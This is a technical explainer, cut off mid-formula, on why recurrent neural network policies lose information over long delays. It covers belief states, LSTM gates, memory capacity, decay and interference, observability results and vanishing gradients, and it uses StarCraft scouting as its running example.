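# Memory limits in recurrent policies and why agents forget distant strategic threats

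## What is a recurrent policy, and why does it need memory?

A recurrent policy is a neural network that controls an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot, and carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step it takes in a new observation and a vector of numbers from the previous step, chooses an action, and passes on an updated vector. Engineers use these networks when a single observation does not show everything that matters. Because the vector stays the same size however long the task lasts, information from an early observation may be lost by the time it becomes important.

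StarCraft, a strategy game in which two players build bases and armies on a large map, is a simple example. Each player sees only the area around their own units, and a "fog of war" hides the rest. Suppose that five minutes into the game, a scout glimpses an enemy building that produces aircraft, and the enemy then shoots the scout down. Scouts often die before they can give a full picture (*Clear the Fog*, 2018). The building disappears from view, and four minutes later the aircraft arrive over a base that has no defenses against them. The building was a distant threat, meaning a danger that an agent observed or could have inferred earlier, that is now out of view, and that will matter many steps later.

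*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 370 milliseconds between observations for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. At that rate, a program receives about 650 observations in the four minutes between the glimpse and the attack.

*Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues, 2018) trained networks on human games of the original StarCraft to infer what the fog concealed, and compared them with simple rules. One rule kept every enemy unit at the place where the player last saw it, and deleted the entry if the player later found that place empty. Another never deleted anything. A variant of this second rule also added whatever the enemy must already own to have produced what the player had seen. This variant was hard to beat for buildings.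 The networks gained most on mobile units, whose last known positions soon become outdated. A memory therefore needs both retention, keeping information usable over a delay, and rewriting, replacing information when newer evidence makes it obsolete.

### Policies and belief states

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action, and here that rule is a neural network. A chess program sees the whole board and needs almost nothing from earlier moves. In a partially observable task, the current observation leaves out information that matters for the decision. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in an office building. If the robot chooses each action from its latest observation alone, it does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Some randomness helps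 it get out of loops, but to act well it has to use its earlier actions and observations.

The ideal record of the past is a belief state: the probabilities of all possible hidden situations given everything observed so far. Bayes' rule keeps it up to date. If b(s) is the current probability of situation s, and the agent takes action a and then observes o, the new probability of each situation s' is

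b'(s') = P(o | s', a) · Σ_s P(s' | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum updates the old probabilities to account for the effects of the action. The factor in front of the sum gives more weight to situations in which the new observation was likely, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent starts on one of those three, with equal chances, and tries to move east. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent west. If the agent does not see the goal after its first move, the probability that it is on the easternmost square rises from 0.33 to 0.45. If it still does not see the goal after a second move, the probability rises to 0.74. The probability changes because the agent's history has grown, even though its view is the same.

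A correct belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that no further detail of the past would improve the agent's estimate of the present or raise its expected reward. A StarCraft player who had one could discard every earlier screen. The belief state would retain what the glimpse implied, as a high probability that the building still stands and a growing probability that aircraft exist.

In most tasks of interest, an agent cannot compute an exact belief state, for two reasons. The update requires the probabilities P, which an agent that learns by trial and error does not know, and the belief state has one entry for every possible situation. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller, in *Reinforcement Learning Using Approximate Belief States*, modelled a machine with four components, each in one of four conditions. This version had 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 states and was the largest they could handle with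 a full belief state in the late 1990s. Synnaeve and colleagues describe a typical StarCraft map as a grid of 512 by 512 tiles. On that grid, a belief state needs about 262,000 entries for the position of one hidden unit and about 69 billion for the joint positions of two, and each player can have up to 200 units.

Approximations can work well. When Rodriguez and colleagues tracked each component of the machine separately, the network's input shrank from 256 numbers to 16, its running time fell from 2.6 hours to 4.7 minutes, and the policy improved. The same approximation did badly in a navigation task, where the value of a position depends heavily on which way the robot faces. For StarCraft, *STARDATA* (2017) mentions earlier programs that used particle filters and Kalman filters, two standard approximate tracking methods, to estimate where an enemy unit had gone after a brief sighting.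 All of these methods need a person to decide what to track.

### The recurrent state

A recurrent policy learns its own summary of the past. Write o_t for the observation at step t and h_t for the recurrent state, the fixed-size vector that the network updates at each step and carries forward. The network computes

h_t = f(h_(t-1), o_t)

and a further part of it, the action rule, reads h_t and picks the next action. Many versions also feed in the previous action. Whatever the action rule can know about the past has to pass through h_t. *Informed POMDP* (2023) divides the learning problem accordingly, into finding an f whose output is a sufficient statistic and finding the best action rule to go with it.

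Like the Bayesian update, the equation makes a new summary from the old one and the latest evidence. But nothing in f guarantees that h_t will be a belief state. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) computed the exact belief state and estimated how many bits of information a network's recurrent state carried about it. In one of their tasks, the T-maze, the agent learns at the start whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end, walks along a corridor of 50 or 100 squares with no further hints, and must then turn toward the treasure. Reward and information rose together during training, and in the shorter maze no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

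This is a correlation, and a high total number of bits doesn't guarantee that the network remembers what it needs. The shorter maze has 102 states, which take 6.7 bits to specify, and only one of those bits gives the direction of the treasure. A network could store more than 5 bits about its position in the corridor and still lack the one it needs to choose the correct turn.

Lambrechts and colleagues also added randomly drifting variables that were irrelevant to the task. As training went on, the recurrent state carried less and less information about them. This is efficient, but if a kind of distant threat seldom lowers the agent's reward during training, the training signal does little to distinguish it from noise.

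### The gates of an LSTM

The most common recurrent network in this field is the LSTM, or long short-term memory. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, designed it so that the error signals used in training would not fade over long delays. Bakker (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, applied it to learning from reward and included a T-maze among the tests. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) then added recurrence to deep Q-learning, which uses a network to estimate the value of each action. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) still describes recurrent networks as the usual way to build a policy that depends on history.

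An LSTM consists of many memory cells, each of which stores one number. Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, give the update of a cell; with capital letters for the gates, it reads

c_t = F_t · c_(t-1) + I_t · z_t

The network then computes the cell's output from the updated number:

h_t = O_t · ψ(c_t)

Here c_t is the stored number, z_t is a candidate for storage that the network computes from the new observation and h_(t-1), and ψ is a function that squashes large values. F_t, I_t and O_t are the forget, input and output gates. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step, using weights learned in training. The forget gate sets how much of the old content is kept, so despite its name, a value of 1 keeps everything. The input gate sets how much of the candidate enters the cell. The output gate sets how much of the content reaches h_t and,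 through it, the action rule. The recurrent state of an LSTM consists of both vectors, c_t and h_t.

To remember the enemy building from the fifth minute to the ninth, some group of cells has to open its input gates at the sighting, then hold its forget gates near 1 and its input gates near 0 for hundreds of steps, and open its output gates in time for the agent to build defences. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that the content would stay constant forever if the forget gates were exactly 1 and the input gates exactly 0. The usual gate function approaches 1 without reaching it, so a little of the content is lost at each step. The network also has to decide at the sighting whether to store it, minutes before any event shows whether it mattered.

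A recurrent network also needs a way to erase what it stores. The original LSTM had no forget gate, and *Learning to Forget* (Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins, 2000) found that it failed on continual versions of benchmark tasks it could otherwise solve. The paper explains that when input arrives in a continuous stream with no marked endings, the stored values can grow until the network breaks down. The forget gate lets a cell learn when to reset itself.

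### Where a threat can get lost

Between the enemy building and the undefended base lie five stages at which things can go wrong.

1. Not observed. The scout never reached the building, or died too soon. The sighting never entered the network, and at best the agent could have inferred the danger from other signs.
2. Not written. The building appeared in the observation, but the recurrent state did not change in a way that recorded it. In an LSTM the input gates may have stayed shut.
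3. Faded or overwritten. The state recorded the building, and later updates shrank the record or put something else in its place.
4. Not read out. The record survived, but did not influence the choice of action. The output gates may have kept it inside the cells, or the action rule may have ignored it.
5. Read out and answered badly. The record influenced the choice, and the agent still chose wrongly: it built the wrong defences, say, or built them too late.

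Strictly speaking, an agent forgets a threat only when its memory of the threat fades or is overwritten. It has not forgotten a threat that it never observed or stored in memory, or one that it remembers but responds to badly.

All five failures look the same from outside, because the agent loses its base in each. To tell them apart, researchers can train a probe, a small predictor that tries to recover a fact from the network's internal state. If a probe can't detect the building just after the agent sees it, the network probably never stored it. If the probe succeeds then but fails three minutes later, the record has decayed or been overwritten. If it succeeds right up to the attack, the agent failed either to read the record or to respond properly to it. Researchers can test which by changing the record and checking whether the agent's actions change.

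An agent can also fail to update its memory, in which case it defends itself against a building that no longer exists. Pöppel and colleagues tested LSTMs on scanning a sequence for the closest match to a reference vector and reporting the value attached to it. The networks struggled to replace a stored value when a closer match appeared.

Win rates alone are weak evidence of which stage is at fault. *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft* (Gehring, Ju and colleagues, 2018) tested an LSTM that switched a StarCraft program between ready-made strategies, based on a summary of the game every five seconds. One version received only the enemy units currently visible. Another received a hand-coded list of all enemy units seen so far, minus those the program had seen destroyed. Against the opponents used in training, they won 87.8% and 88.6% of games respectively,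 compared with 79.3% for the program without switching. Against two unfamiliar opponents, the list gave no consistent advantage. The LSTM may have retained the sightings by itself, or choosing a strategy may require few of them. The results can't distinguish these explanations without a version that had neither the list nor a recurrent state. The network also had a side branch that estimated the enemy's true unit counts from the LSTM's output. In two example games, the estimates followed the real counts closely, but the program still lost one of them.

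### Forgetting across training

In work on game-playing agents, "forgetting" also commonly refers to the way later training can damage a skill the agent learned earlier. This damage occurs in the network's weights, which change during training. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber distinguish the long-term memory in these slowly changing weights from the short-term memory that a recurrent network holds in its activations. The recurrent state is part of the activations, and it starts afresh with each game and changes at every step.

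In self-play, an agent trains against itself. It may keep improving against its current self while losing the ability to beat an older version, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls the most salient drawback of self-play. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that favours rock gives way to one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again, without any real progress.

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect in a reduced version of AlphaStar's training, with one map and one pairing of the game's factions. For each way of choosing training opponents, they took the agent's win rate against the past version it did worst against, averaged over time. This minimum win rate was 46% under plain self-play, 69% when the agent met all its past versions equally often, 70% when it met the hardest ones more often, and 71% when half the games followed that weighted scheme and half were self-play. Plain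 self-play still produced a strong agent overall, with an Elo rating of 1,519, compared with 1,143 for the equal mixture and 1,540 for the combined scheme. An agent can therefore be strong overall and still have lost the answer to some old strategy. Vinyals and colleagues note that the measure is a proxy, and because it uses only the worst opponent, 46% does not mean that the agent lost to its past versions on average. In the full training run, they reserved 15% of the main agents' games for past versions that those agents could no longer beat and for agents trained to exploit them.

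Either kind of forgetting could cause the agent to lose its base to the aircraft. The agent may respond badly because its weights have lost the right defence, even though its recurrent state still records the building. If the recurrent state has lost the building, the agent may have no reason to use a defence that its weights still encode. Practice against old opponents addresses the weights directly, but it does not enlarge h_t or make information last longer there. From here on, forgetting means the loss of information from the recurrent state within a single game or task.

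## How much can a fixed-size memory hold, and how fast does it fade?

To tell N situations apart, a memory needs log2 N bits, because b bits have 2^b possible settings. Ten independent yes-or-no facts about an enemy, such as whether it owns each of ten buildings, allow 2^10 = 1,024 situations, which take 10 bits. A recurrent state usually has room for far more. For example, a state of 512 numbers stored at 32 bits each has 16,384 bits.

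*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives a formula that converts bits into a limit on recall. Suppose a state has B bits, each item to remember has V possible values, and the network may get a fraction e of the items wrong. The number of items it can recall is then at most

B / ((1 − e) · log2 V − 1)

A 16,384-bit memory can hold at most about 1,840 items when each item has 1,024 possible values and 1% errors are allowed. No rule for writing and erasing can exceed this limit, but a trained network may store far fewer items.

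### What trained networks store

Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much six kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs, can store. They trained each kind hundreds or thousands of times to find good settings. In one test, a network received 64 random numbers at once and had to reproduce them some steps later. Every kind succeeded with at least 64 units per layer and made errors with fewer, so each unit can hold about one real number from the past.

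They also trained networks to memorize random labels for random inputs and found that the weights stored about 5 bits per parameter (range 3 to 6). This is the capacity of the weights, not the amount the recurrent state retains within a game.

Collins and colleagues concluded that the capacity to remember inputs is not a practical bottleneck. Gates use parameters, so an LSTM has fewer units than a plain recurrent network with the same number of parameters. If the number of units were the limit, the plain network would probably have done better on tasks such as predicting text, and it did not. But their storage test used a single input, while a game agent receives a new one at every step.

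*Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) deals with this harder case for linear recurrences, recurrent networks whose state update is linear in the old state. The network receives a new random number at each step. For each delay k, a score between 0 and 1 measures how well a linear readout can reconstruct the number received k steps earlier. The scores for all delays add up to at most N, the number of units. A network with 512 units could recall the last 512 steps perfectly, or the last 5,120 steps with an average score of 0.1. For an agent that observes a game 7.5 times a second, 512 steps is about 68 seconds. But game observations are much more predictable than random numbers, and an agent does not need to reconstruct most of them.

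Networks with ample capacity can still forget a single bit. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) showed agents a yes-or-no cue, then a string of blank observations, and then asked for the cue. Agents with a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, answered perfectly at delays of up to 128 steps, and agents with a linear recurrence did so at up to 512. These limits are approximate because the tested delays doubled each time. Each agent had more than a million parameters, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why it failed to remember one bit for longer. A GRU whose recurrent weights stayed at their random starting values did as well as the trained one.

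Enlarging the state does not reliably help either. *On Memory* (2025) reports a test with a world model, a network that predicts what an agent will see. Increasing the recurrent state from 512 to 2,048 numbers lowered the similarity between predicted and real images from 0.75 to 0.71 at 10 steps and from 0.51 to 0.41 at 50 steps, but raised it slightly at 20 steps.

### How a stored signal fades

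If a network multiplies a stored number by f at every step and adds nothing to it, a fraction f^t of the number remains after t steps. For an agent that makes 7.5 observations a second and saw a threat five minutes ago, t is 2,250.

| Fraction kept per step (f) | Time until half is gone | Fraction left after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9 seconds | 0.00000000015 |
| 0.999 | 92 seconds | 0.11 |
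| 0.9999 | 15 minutes | 0.80 |

In an LSTM, f is the value of the forget gate, which is 1/(1 + e^(−x)) for a weighted sum x, so f = 0.99 requires x ≈ 4.6 and f = 0.9999 requires x ≈ 9.2. The fraction of the signal left is the product of the gate's values at all steps. If the gate is 0.9999 at every step except one, when it drops to 0.1, the fraction left after five minutes is 0.08 instead of 0.80.

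Networks with nonlinear updates follow the same law if they contract, meaning that two different states always move closer together when they receive the same input. Let ρ be the largest fraction of the distance that can remain after one step. Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, proved that, for random inputs, the average effect on the output of an input from n steps ago is at most

M · K · ρ^n

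Here K limits how strongly an input can affect the state, and M limits how strongly the state can affect the output. Extra units do not remove this limit. Song trained linear recurrences with a fixed ρ to reproduce signals that depended on the past. The largest network left 0.0007% of the signal's variation unexplained when that dependence faded at the network's own rate, but 4.5% when it faded more slowly. In the slower case, adding units made almost no difference.

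A longer memory therefore requires a ρ closer to 1, where a small change in the weights can turn decay into growth. At f = 1.01, a stored number would grow about five-billion-fold in 2,250 steps. *Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) shows that tasks whose memory fades more slowly than exponentially push the recurrent weights toward this edge of stability. Some newer linear recurrences use formulas for their weights that rule out such growth.

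A nonlinear network can also escape decay by latching onto one of two stable values. Wang and colleagues give an example of a GRU in which one of the stored numbers follows

w_t = ½ w_(t-1) + ½ tanh(2 w_(t-1))

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. A small positive w grows until it settles near 0.96, and a small negative one settles near −0.96. Small disturbances then die out, so the sign of w preserves one bit indefinitely. Song's limit does not apply, because two states on either side of zero move apart. In this example no input reaches w, so it can only preserve its starting sign. For a latch to store a threat, a sighting has to flip it and ordinary observations have to leave it unchanged.

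### Interference from new inputs

Decay alone does not have to destroy a memory. If nothing else entered the cell, a later part of the network could recover the faint remainder by multiplying it by a large number, within the limits of the computer's precision. But new inputs keep adding to the same cell, which makes the remainder harder to recover.

A memory cell that decays more slowly keeps more of an old signal, but also more old noise. Suppose a sighting puts the value 1 into a cell, and every later step adds an independent random amount with a typical size of 0.1. If the cell keeps everything (f = 1), the signal is still exactly 1 after 2,250 steps, but the noise has reached a typical total of 4.7, because independent amounts add up with the square root of their number. At f = 0.9999, the signal is 0.80 and the noise 4.3. At f = 0.99, the noise is only 0.7, but the signal is almost zero.

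At f = 0.9999, the random additions must stay below about 0.02 per step to keep the signal above the noise. In an LSTM, the input gate limits their size. A network can also store the sighting as a pattern across many units that later inputs do not disturb, but it has only as many independent patterns as units.

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, distinguished interference from lack of space as causes of failed recall. They gave small networks a list of key-value pairs, then asked for the value paired with one key. One type of linear recurrence, with a state of 1,024 numbers, recalled values from lists of 32 pairs with 98% accuracy. When they gave a two-layer version only four pairs but added irrelevant items before the question, accuracy fell to 1.8%, about the level of chance.

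Four pairs take less space than 32, so capacity was not the problem. Gradual decay does not explain the failure either, because accuracy was just as low in sequences of 64 items as in sequences of 256. Boesch and Wee concluded that the irrelevant items overwrote the pairs because the network had not learned to ignore them. When they varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training, seven out of ten networks of the same design learned the task, so the design was capable of it. Chance-level accuracy could also mean that the networks trained without this variation never stored the pairs. All of these networks were tiny by current standards.

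### When forgetting is harmless

Losing an old observation costs nothing if newer ones supply the same information. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, made this idea precise. Take any two belief states b and b', and let O(b) and O(b') be the probabilities they imply for the current observation. A task is γ-observable if, for some γ above zero,

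‖O(b) − O(b')‖ ≥ γ · ‖b − b'‖

The double bars mean the sum of absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. Under the condition, beliefs that differ a lot also predict noticeably different observations. γ is 1/2 for a sensor that reports the true situation half the time and a random one otherwise.

Suppose one agent starts with the correct belief state and another starts with equal probabilities for every possible situation. Both then receive the same observations and apply Bayes' rule. Golowich and colleagues proved that their beliefs converge exponentially fast. In the informal version of the theorem, the expected distance between the beliefs after t steps is at most S · (1 − γ⁴)^t, where S is the number of possible situations. An agent can therefore act almost optimally using only a fairly short window of recent history. The result places no conditions on how the hidden situation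 changes.

A threat that the agent never sees again breaks the condition. The belief that an enemy building stands in the fog and the belief that it does not are at distance 2, the largest possible value. While the fog hides the site and the building has no visible effects, the agent would expect the same observations under either belief. The left side of the inequality is therefore 0, and no positive γ satisfies it. Golowich and colleagues point out that a classic proof of how hard planning can be relies on tasks of this kind, in which the agent gets no observations of the hidden state.

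An old observation can stay important without requiring a large memory. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, replaced observability with a weaker condition, decodability. It requires that a guess based only on the current observation identify the true situation with probability at least ρ, whatever that situation is (this ρ is unrelated to Song's). If the only unknown is whether the hidden building still stands, a coin toss is right half the time in either case. Decodability therefore holds with ρ = 1/2, even though no positive γ satisfies observability.

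Their planner makes such a guess at every step, so over a long enough stretch at least one guess is almost certainly right. If the planner could identify that guess, it could start from that situation and ignore everything earlier. Because it can't, it stores the recent observations and actions and, for each recent step, the probability that the latest correct guess happened then. The older past influences the planner through these probabilities. For any fixed ρ, Dobson and colleagues proved that this summary is enough to find a nearly optimal policy in far less than exponential time. The running time rises steeply as ρ falls, and with ten hidden yes-or-no facts ρ drops to 1/1,024. Both this planner and that of Golowich and colleagues are given the task's probabilities in advance, unlike a recurrent policy.

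### When a memory should fade

Forgetting is right when the world changes out of sight. Suppose that at each step, with probability ε, the enemy removes a hidden building if it stands or rebuilds it if it does not. If the agent gives probability p to the building standing now, its probability for the next step should be

p' = (1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Confidence, measured as the distance from ½, shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε each step. This is the same exponential decay as before, with f = 1 − 2ε, but here it follows from the rules of probability. At 7.5 steps a second, f = 0.99 suits a fact that changes about every 27 seconds, and f = 0.9999 suits one that changes about every 44 minutes. No single rate suits both. This is consistent with Synnaeve and colleagues' finding that, in StarCraft, remembered buildings stayed useful for much longer than remembered positions of mobile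 units.

Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that also receive noisy evidence at every step. In their model, the hidden situation follows a fixed pattern but departs from it with a small probability proportional to ε. The memory holds one score for each possible situation. If the pattern is a repeating cycle, the update is

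w_k = (1 − δ) P w_(k-1) + δ log L(y_k)

P moves each score to the situation that comes next in the pattern. L(y_k) lists how probable the new observation y_k is in each situation. The agent's best guess is the situation with the highest score. The number δ sets the weight of new evidence, from 0, where the agent ignores all new evidence, to 1, where only the latest observation counts.

A small δ averages over many observations, which cancels out noise but delays the response to a change. After a departure from the pattern, the scores need roughly 1/δ steps to catch up. Departures happen at a rate of about ε, so the delay causes errors in a fraction of about ε/δ of all steps. Noise also causes errors, and these become exponentially rarer as 1/δ grows. Zhao and colleagues proved that a good choice is

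δ = λ / log(1/ε)

where λ is a small enough constant. The long-run error rate is then at most of order ε log(1/ε). The best possible guesses, which use the exact belief state, have an error rate of the same order.

In a more predictable world ε is smaller, so δ should be smaller and the memory should decay more slowly. The change is gradual because of the logarithm. In an example with two situations, Zhao and colleagues set λ to 0.7. With ε = 1/30, the memory keeps 79% of its old scores at each step, and with ε = 1/250 it keeps 87%. At ε = 1/2, both situations are equally likely at the next step, so old observations have no value. In simulations, the error rate fell toward zero as ε shrank, but not when they fixed δ at 0 or 1.

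The update adapts a method for groups of agents that pool evidence. *Adaptive Social Learning* (2020) describes a drawback of that method. With a fixed δ, the error rate levels off above zero, whereas a method that never discounts old evidence keeps improving as long as the world stays the same.

The theorem assumes that observations eventually distinguish any two situations in the pattern, but observations don't show whether a building hidden by fog is still standing. While the site stays hidden, each new observation adds the same amount to the scores for "standing" and "gone", and the difference between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ at each step. If the memory keeps 87% per step, about 0.1% of the difference remains after 50 steps (less than 7 seconds), and the implied probabilities return to almost 50:50. For a building that never changes, the exact Bayesian update would preserve the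 difference. A decay rate that works well with steady, noisy evidence can therefore be much too fast for a single sighting of a lasting threat.

However, exact scores can be hard to learn from. Zhao and colleagues trained agents in a small game on a ring of 12 positions. Agents that used the exact scores directly learned slowly and unreliably because the scores kept drifting further below zero. Agents learned quickly from the decaying scores, which stayed within bounds. The best results came from converting the exact scores into probabilities first.

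### Sliding windows and memory traces

A sliding window keeps the last m observations exactly and drops everything older, so nothing in it fades. This is enough if m is at least the task's memory length, the shortest stretch of past observations that determines the right action. Learning what to do with the window is difficult because Y possible observations give Y^m possible windows, and without further assumptions an agent has to learn about each one separately.

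*Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, the number of trials needed to learn a task grows at least as fast as A^m, where A is the number of available actions and m is the memory length, even when m is known. With two actions and a memory length of 30 steps, or 4 seconds of play, A^m is about a billion.

Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, compared windows with a running average of the past, which they call a memory trace:

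z_t = λ z_(t-1) + (1 − λ) y_t

Here λ is the fraction of the old trace that remains at each step, and y_t is a list with a 1 for the current observation and a 0 for every other possible one. The trace has Y entries, however long the history is.

In exact arithmetic, a trace can preserve a whole finite history. If λ is a ratio of whole numbers, such as 99/100, any two different finite histories produce different traces. But the differences may be tiny, because if two histories share their last m observations, their traces lie within √2 · λ^m of each other. If λ is 0.99 and the histories differ only in what happened more than five minutes ago, a function needs a slope of almost 5 billion to output 0 for one and 1 for the other. AIhub's *Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025) compares reading out the distant past to zooming in on a picture. Neural networks learn functions with smaller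 slopes more easily, so Eberhard and colleagues limited the slope, and therefore the zoom, and analysed how much data learning would take.

If λ is below ½, each observation outweighs all earlier ones combined, and learning with traces is about as hard as learning with windows. With a larger λ it can be far easier, as in the T-maze, where the cue appears at the start of a corridor. For a corridor of k squares and Y possible observations, the complexity of the learning problem grows at least as fast as Y^k with windows, but no faster than k^(Y−1) with traces. With Y = 4 and k = 50, Y^k is about 10^30 and k^(Y−1) is 125,000. These figures describe growth rates, not numbers of games.

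In T-maze experiments, agents with traces handled long corridors better than agents whose window covered the whole corridor. In a noisy random walk with 11 possible observations, a trace-based predictor with 11 weights predicted future rewards more accurately than a full-window predictor with 11^m weights.

For the T-maze, Eberhard and colleagues set λ to (k − 1)/k. A smaller λ makes the cue fade too fast, and a larger one makes it enter the trace too weakly. Even with the best compromise, a sighting from 2,250 steps ago has a weight of only about 0.00016. That is enough in an empty corridor, where nearly all other observations are identical, but in a busy game, thousands of varied observations would compete with it. An LSTM avoids this compromise because its input and forget gates are separate, but training has to find the right settings for them.

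## Why does training often fail to teach an agent to remember?

A recurrent network learns what to store through training, which adjusts its weights in whatever direction would have raised reward or reduced an error. For an agent to learn to remember an enemy building, a loss minutes later has to change the weights that processed the sighting. The training signal usually shrinks as it passes back through earlier time steps, and engineers often cut it off to save computer memory. The signal also starts out weak if forgetting rarely makes the agent lose a game.

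### How error signals fade

The standard training method is backpropagation through time. The computer runs the network forward over a sequence and stores every intermediate value. It then works backward from each error and calculates how a small change in each earlier state would have altered it. Let E_t be the error at step t and θ the weights. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the gradient, the direction and size of the weight change that training makes, as a sum over all earlier steps k:

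∂E_t/∂θ = Σ_k (∂E_t/∂h_t) · (∂h_t/∂h_k) · (∂h_k/∂θ)

The last factor is the immediate effect of the weights on the state at step k. The middle factor measures how much a small change in that state still matters at step t. By the chain rule, it is a product of step-to-step derivatives:

∂h_t/∂h_k = (∂h_t/∂h_(t-1)) · (∂h_(t-1)/∂h_(t-2)) · … · (∂h_(k+1)/∂h_k)

If every step multiplies small changes by at most η, and η is below 1, the product is at most η^(t−k). It shrinks exponentially with the delay, a problem researchers call the vanishing gradient. In a plain recurrent network, each factor combines the recurrent weights with the slope of the squashing function. That slope is at most 1 for tanh and ¼ for the logistic function, so a logistic network's gradient vanishes even if its weights triple the state at every step.

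*Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2025) shows that the gradient passing back along an LSTM's memory cell is multiplied at each step by the value of the forget gate. When the gate's weighted sum is 0, that value is ½, so after 30 steps, or four seconds at 7.5 observations a second, only about a billionth of the gradient is left. The stored content fades at the same rate, so an LSTM that does not yet keep a sighting gets almost no signal that it should.

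The total gradient can still be large because it includes terms from recent steps, which dominate what the network learns. If the factors exceed 1, the product can explode instead. Pascanu and colleagues proposed clipping, which scales the gradient down whenever its size passes a threshold. Clipping prevents destructive jumps in the weights but can't restore a vanished signal.

A faint gradient signal is hard to learn from because each batch of training games gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient. Livi calculated how many examples training needs to detect a dependency through this noise. For ordinary bell-shaped noise, the number grows as 1/f², where f is the strength of the gradient signal at that delay. With a forget gate of 0.99, f halves about every nine seconds of play, so the number of examples needed quadruples. A one-minute delay therefore requires about 8,500 times as many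 examples as no delay. The analysis uses a first-order approximation of the gradient, so these figures indicate a trend.

### The conflict between storage and learning

A network can protect information from fading by latching onto one of two stable values. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed that this protection makes the stored information hard to learn. They wanted a system that could store a bit for any length of time, resist irrelevant inputs, and learn in a reasonable time. Their simplest test used a single neuron:

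x_t = tanh(w · x_(t-1) + u_t)

When w is above 1, the neuron has one positive and one negative stable value, and inputs u_t below a critical size cannot flip its sign, however long they continue. Bengio and colleagues tried to train the neuron to end up positive for one class of sequences and negative for the other. Training could adjust the first three inputs, and the rest were random noise. Over 20 steps, training seldom succeeded if the noise was strong or w started too low. They then started w at 1.25, high enough for the neuron to hold its sign, so that training only had to learn the inputs. Success still became very rare as the sequences grew longer.

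A latch resists noise because each step shrinks small disturbances. The gradient measures the effect of a small disturbance, so it shrinks too. Bengio and colleagues proved that while a system stays robustly latched, the derivative of its current state with respect to an old one tends to zero. In a GRU example from Wang and colleagues, a stored number settles near 0.96 and keeps its sign forever. Near that value, each step multiplies a small change by about 0.58, so after 50 steps about two trillionths of it remain. The gradient doesn't reflect that a large change at the start would have flipped the sign and altered everything afterward.

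Suppose one part of a network detects the enemy building and another part stores the result. Until the storage works, the detector's output has no effect on the later loss, so the detector receives almost no gradient. Once the storage can hold the result reliably, the detector's output does affect the loss, but the gradient vanishes on its way back to the detector.

Bengio and colleagues also tried simulated annealing, a random search that uses no gradients. It did well on all three of their test problems but took about ten times as much training as the other methods. The networks could therefore represent the solutions, but the solutions were hard to find by gradient descent.

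Their proof applies to latches. An LSTM cell can instead protect its content by closing the input gate to keep noise out. With the forget gate near 1, small changes to that content then persist, and so does the gradient. But the network has to learn when to close the input gate, and it starts learning this while the gradient is still weak.

### Long memory makes learning sensitive

A gradient that survives the journey can still be hard to use. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, found that as a network's memory gets longer, small changes in its weights cause larger and larger changes in its output, even if gradients do not explode. A single linear cell shows why. Suppose it receives the input 1 at every step:

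h_t = λ h_(t-1) + 1

If a memory cell multiplies its value by λ at each step and then adds 1, the value eventually settles at 1/(1 − λ). Raising λ from 0.9999 to 0.99995 doubles this from 10,000 to 20,000, even though every step-to-step derivative in the cell is still below 1. The same increase from λ = 0.5 changes it only from 2 to 2.0002. A weight update that barely affects a short memory can therefore disrupt a long one, while updates small enough for the long memory may be too small for the rest of the network.

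In *Revisiting the problem of learning long-term dependencies in recurrent neural networks*, Johnston, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained more than 40,000 recurrent networks. They found that the learning rate, which scales each weight update, strongly affected whether a network learned long-term dependencies. Their results contradicted the common belief that networks with vanishing or exploding gradients learn these dependencies poorly. They also found that networks can learn dynamics that the 1994 analysis of latches does not cover. Vanishing gradients are an obstacle, but their presence during training does not reliably predict failure.

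### Cutting the signal short

Because backpropagation through time stores every intermediate value, its memory use grows with the length of the sequence. A 15-minute game at 7.5 observations a second has 6,750 steps. Engineers therefore usually truncate the calculation to the last T steps and treat the state before them as a fixed input. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which credits this method to Williams and Peng (1990), gives the truncated effect of the weights on the state as

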